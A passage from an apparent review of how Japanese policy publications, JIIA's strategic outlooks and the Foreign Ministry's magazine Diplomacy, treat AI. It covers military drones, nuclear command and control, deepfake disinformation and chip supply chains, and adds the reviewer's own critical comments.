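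The panel wanted humans to stay in control of military AI, especially where it involves nuclear weapons, and JIIA reports that an international agreement on this is taking shape. The session also covered the benefits of AI, such as more precise targeting by Ukraine's forces. According to the summary, UN members other than the major powers see more risks than opportunities in AI because they know less about it. A simpler explanation is that countries more likely to be targets of these weapons than to own them have good reason to see the risks.

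#### JIIA's outlooks for 2025 and 2026

JIIA published its *Strategic Outlook 2025* in the same month as the conference. In the chapter on AI and drones, the JIIA researcher Yoshida Yuichi describes how Ukraine has fought effectively with modified commercial drones and AI support systems at fairly low cost. Governments in Southeast Asia and Africa are very interested in this technology, which they could use to watch borders and fight crime. But where the army also does the policing, an authoritarian government could easily turn it on its own citizens. Yoshida also discusses Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza to recognise targets and largely automate attacks. If other states adopt similar systems, targeting mistakes could kill more civilians.

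Cheap drones give poorer armed forces a capability they lacked, which complicates the worry raised at the conference about a widening gap. Yoshida expects competition among the great powers to depend on *swarms*, groups of drones that coordinate an operation among themselves. China is ahead in hardware and plans to deploy large numbers of cheap drones near its own coast. The United States is better at software and is concentrating on advanced long-range drones.

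Yoshida recommends that Japan write a doctrine for drones and reconsider its radio law, which limits both the performance of drones and the power of anti-drone weapons. Yoshida also wants Japan to use the Hiroshima AI Process to promote ethical use and prevent repression when it helps developing countries build AI infrastructure. It is not clear how this would work, because the Hiroshima code is for organisations that develop advanced AI, not for users such as a police force that buys surveillance drones. Conditions on the aid would probably be more effective.

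In another chapter, Kuwahara Kyoko writes about AI-generated disinformation. She cites Sumsub, an identity-verification company, which reported that the number of deepfakes rose tenfold worldwide and by 2,800% in Japan between 2022 and 2023. Sumsub has a commercial interest in the problem, and percentage increases this large can start from a very low number. Kuwahara wants Japan to rely less on correcting false stories and more on *prebunking*, which means preparing people for likely falsehoods before they spread. She argues that Japan has had enough disasters to predict what kinds of rumour will follow the next one.

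The 2026 outlook has eight chapters instead of fourteen, and none is about AI. JIIA discusses AI chips and Pax Silica in the chapter on economic security. The United States launched Pax Silica, a group that includes Japan, in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, computing and critical minerals.

Akiyama, who wrote the opening essay of No. 730, also discusses AI in the chapter on nuclear weapons. Akiyama warns that AI, cyber and space technologies are starting to affect the command and control of nuclear weapons, just as the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expires. Leaders would then have to manage a crisis without being able to verify the other side's arsenal. Akiyama doesn't say which uses of AI are dangerous, though it matters a great deal whether a system sorts radar data or recommends a launch.

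### AI in the Foreign Ministry's magazine

The Foreign Ministry's magazine, *Diplomacy*, has given AI more space. Issue No. 94 (November/December 2025) has a focus section called "Facing the Age of Crisis through AI". Murano Masashi of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes there about nuclear deterrence, with a subtitle about both progress in implementation and new uncertainties. The newspaper journalist Iizuka Keiko covers a dialogue between philosophers and industry on human values, and Nakatani Sumie of Hitotsubashi University writes about AI in science diplomacy, particularly in disaster management. The issue's main feature, on Xi Jinping's government, includes an article by Marukawa Tomoo on China's rise in AI.

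The magazine's previous issue (外交, 2025) has an article by Kobayashi Akihito on AI-driven botnets, networks of automated accounts that manipulate social media. The two issues together have five articles with AI in their titles, compared with none in the twelve issues of *Kokusai Mondai* from April 2023 to February 2025. The periods do not overlap, so part of the difference may be that AI had become a bigger subject by late 2025.
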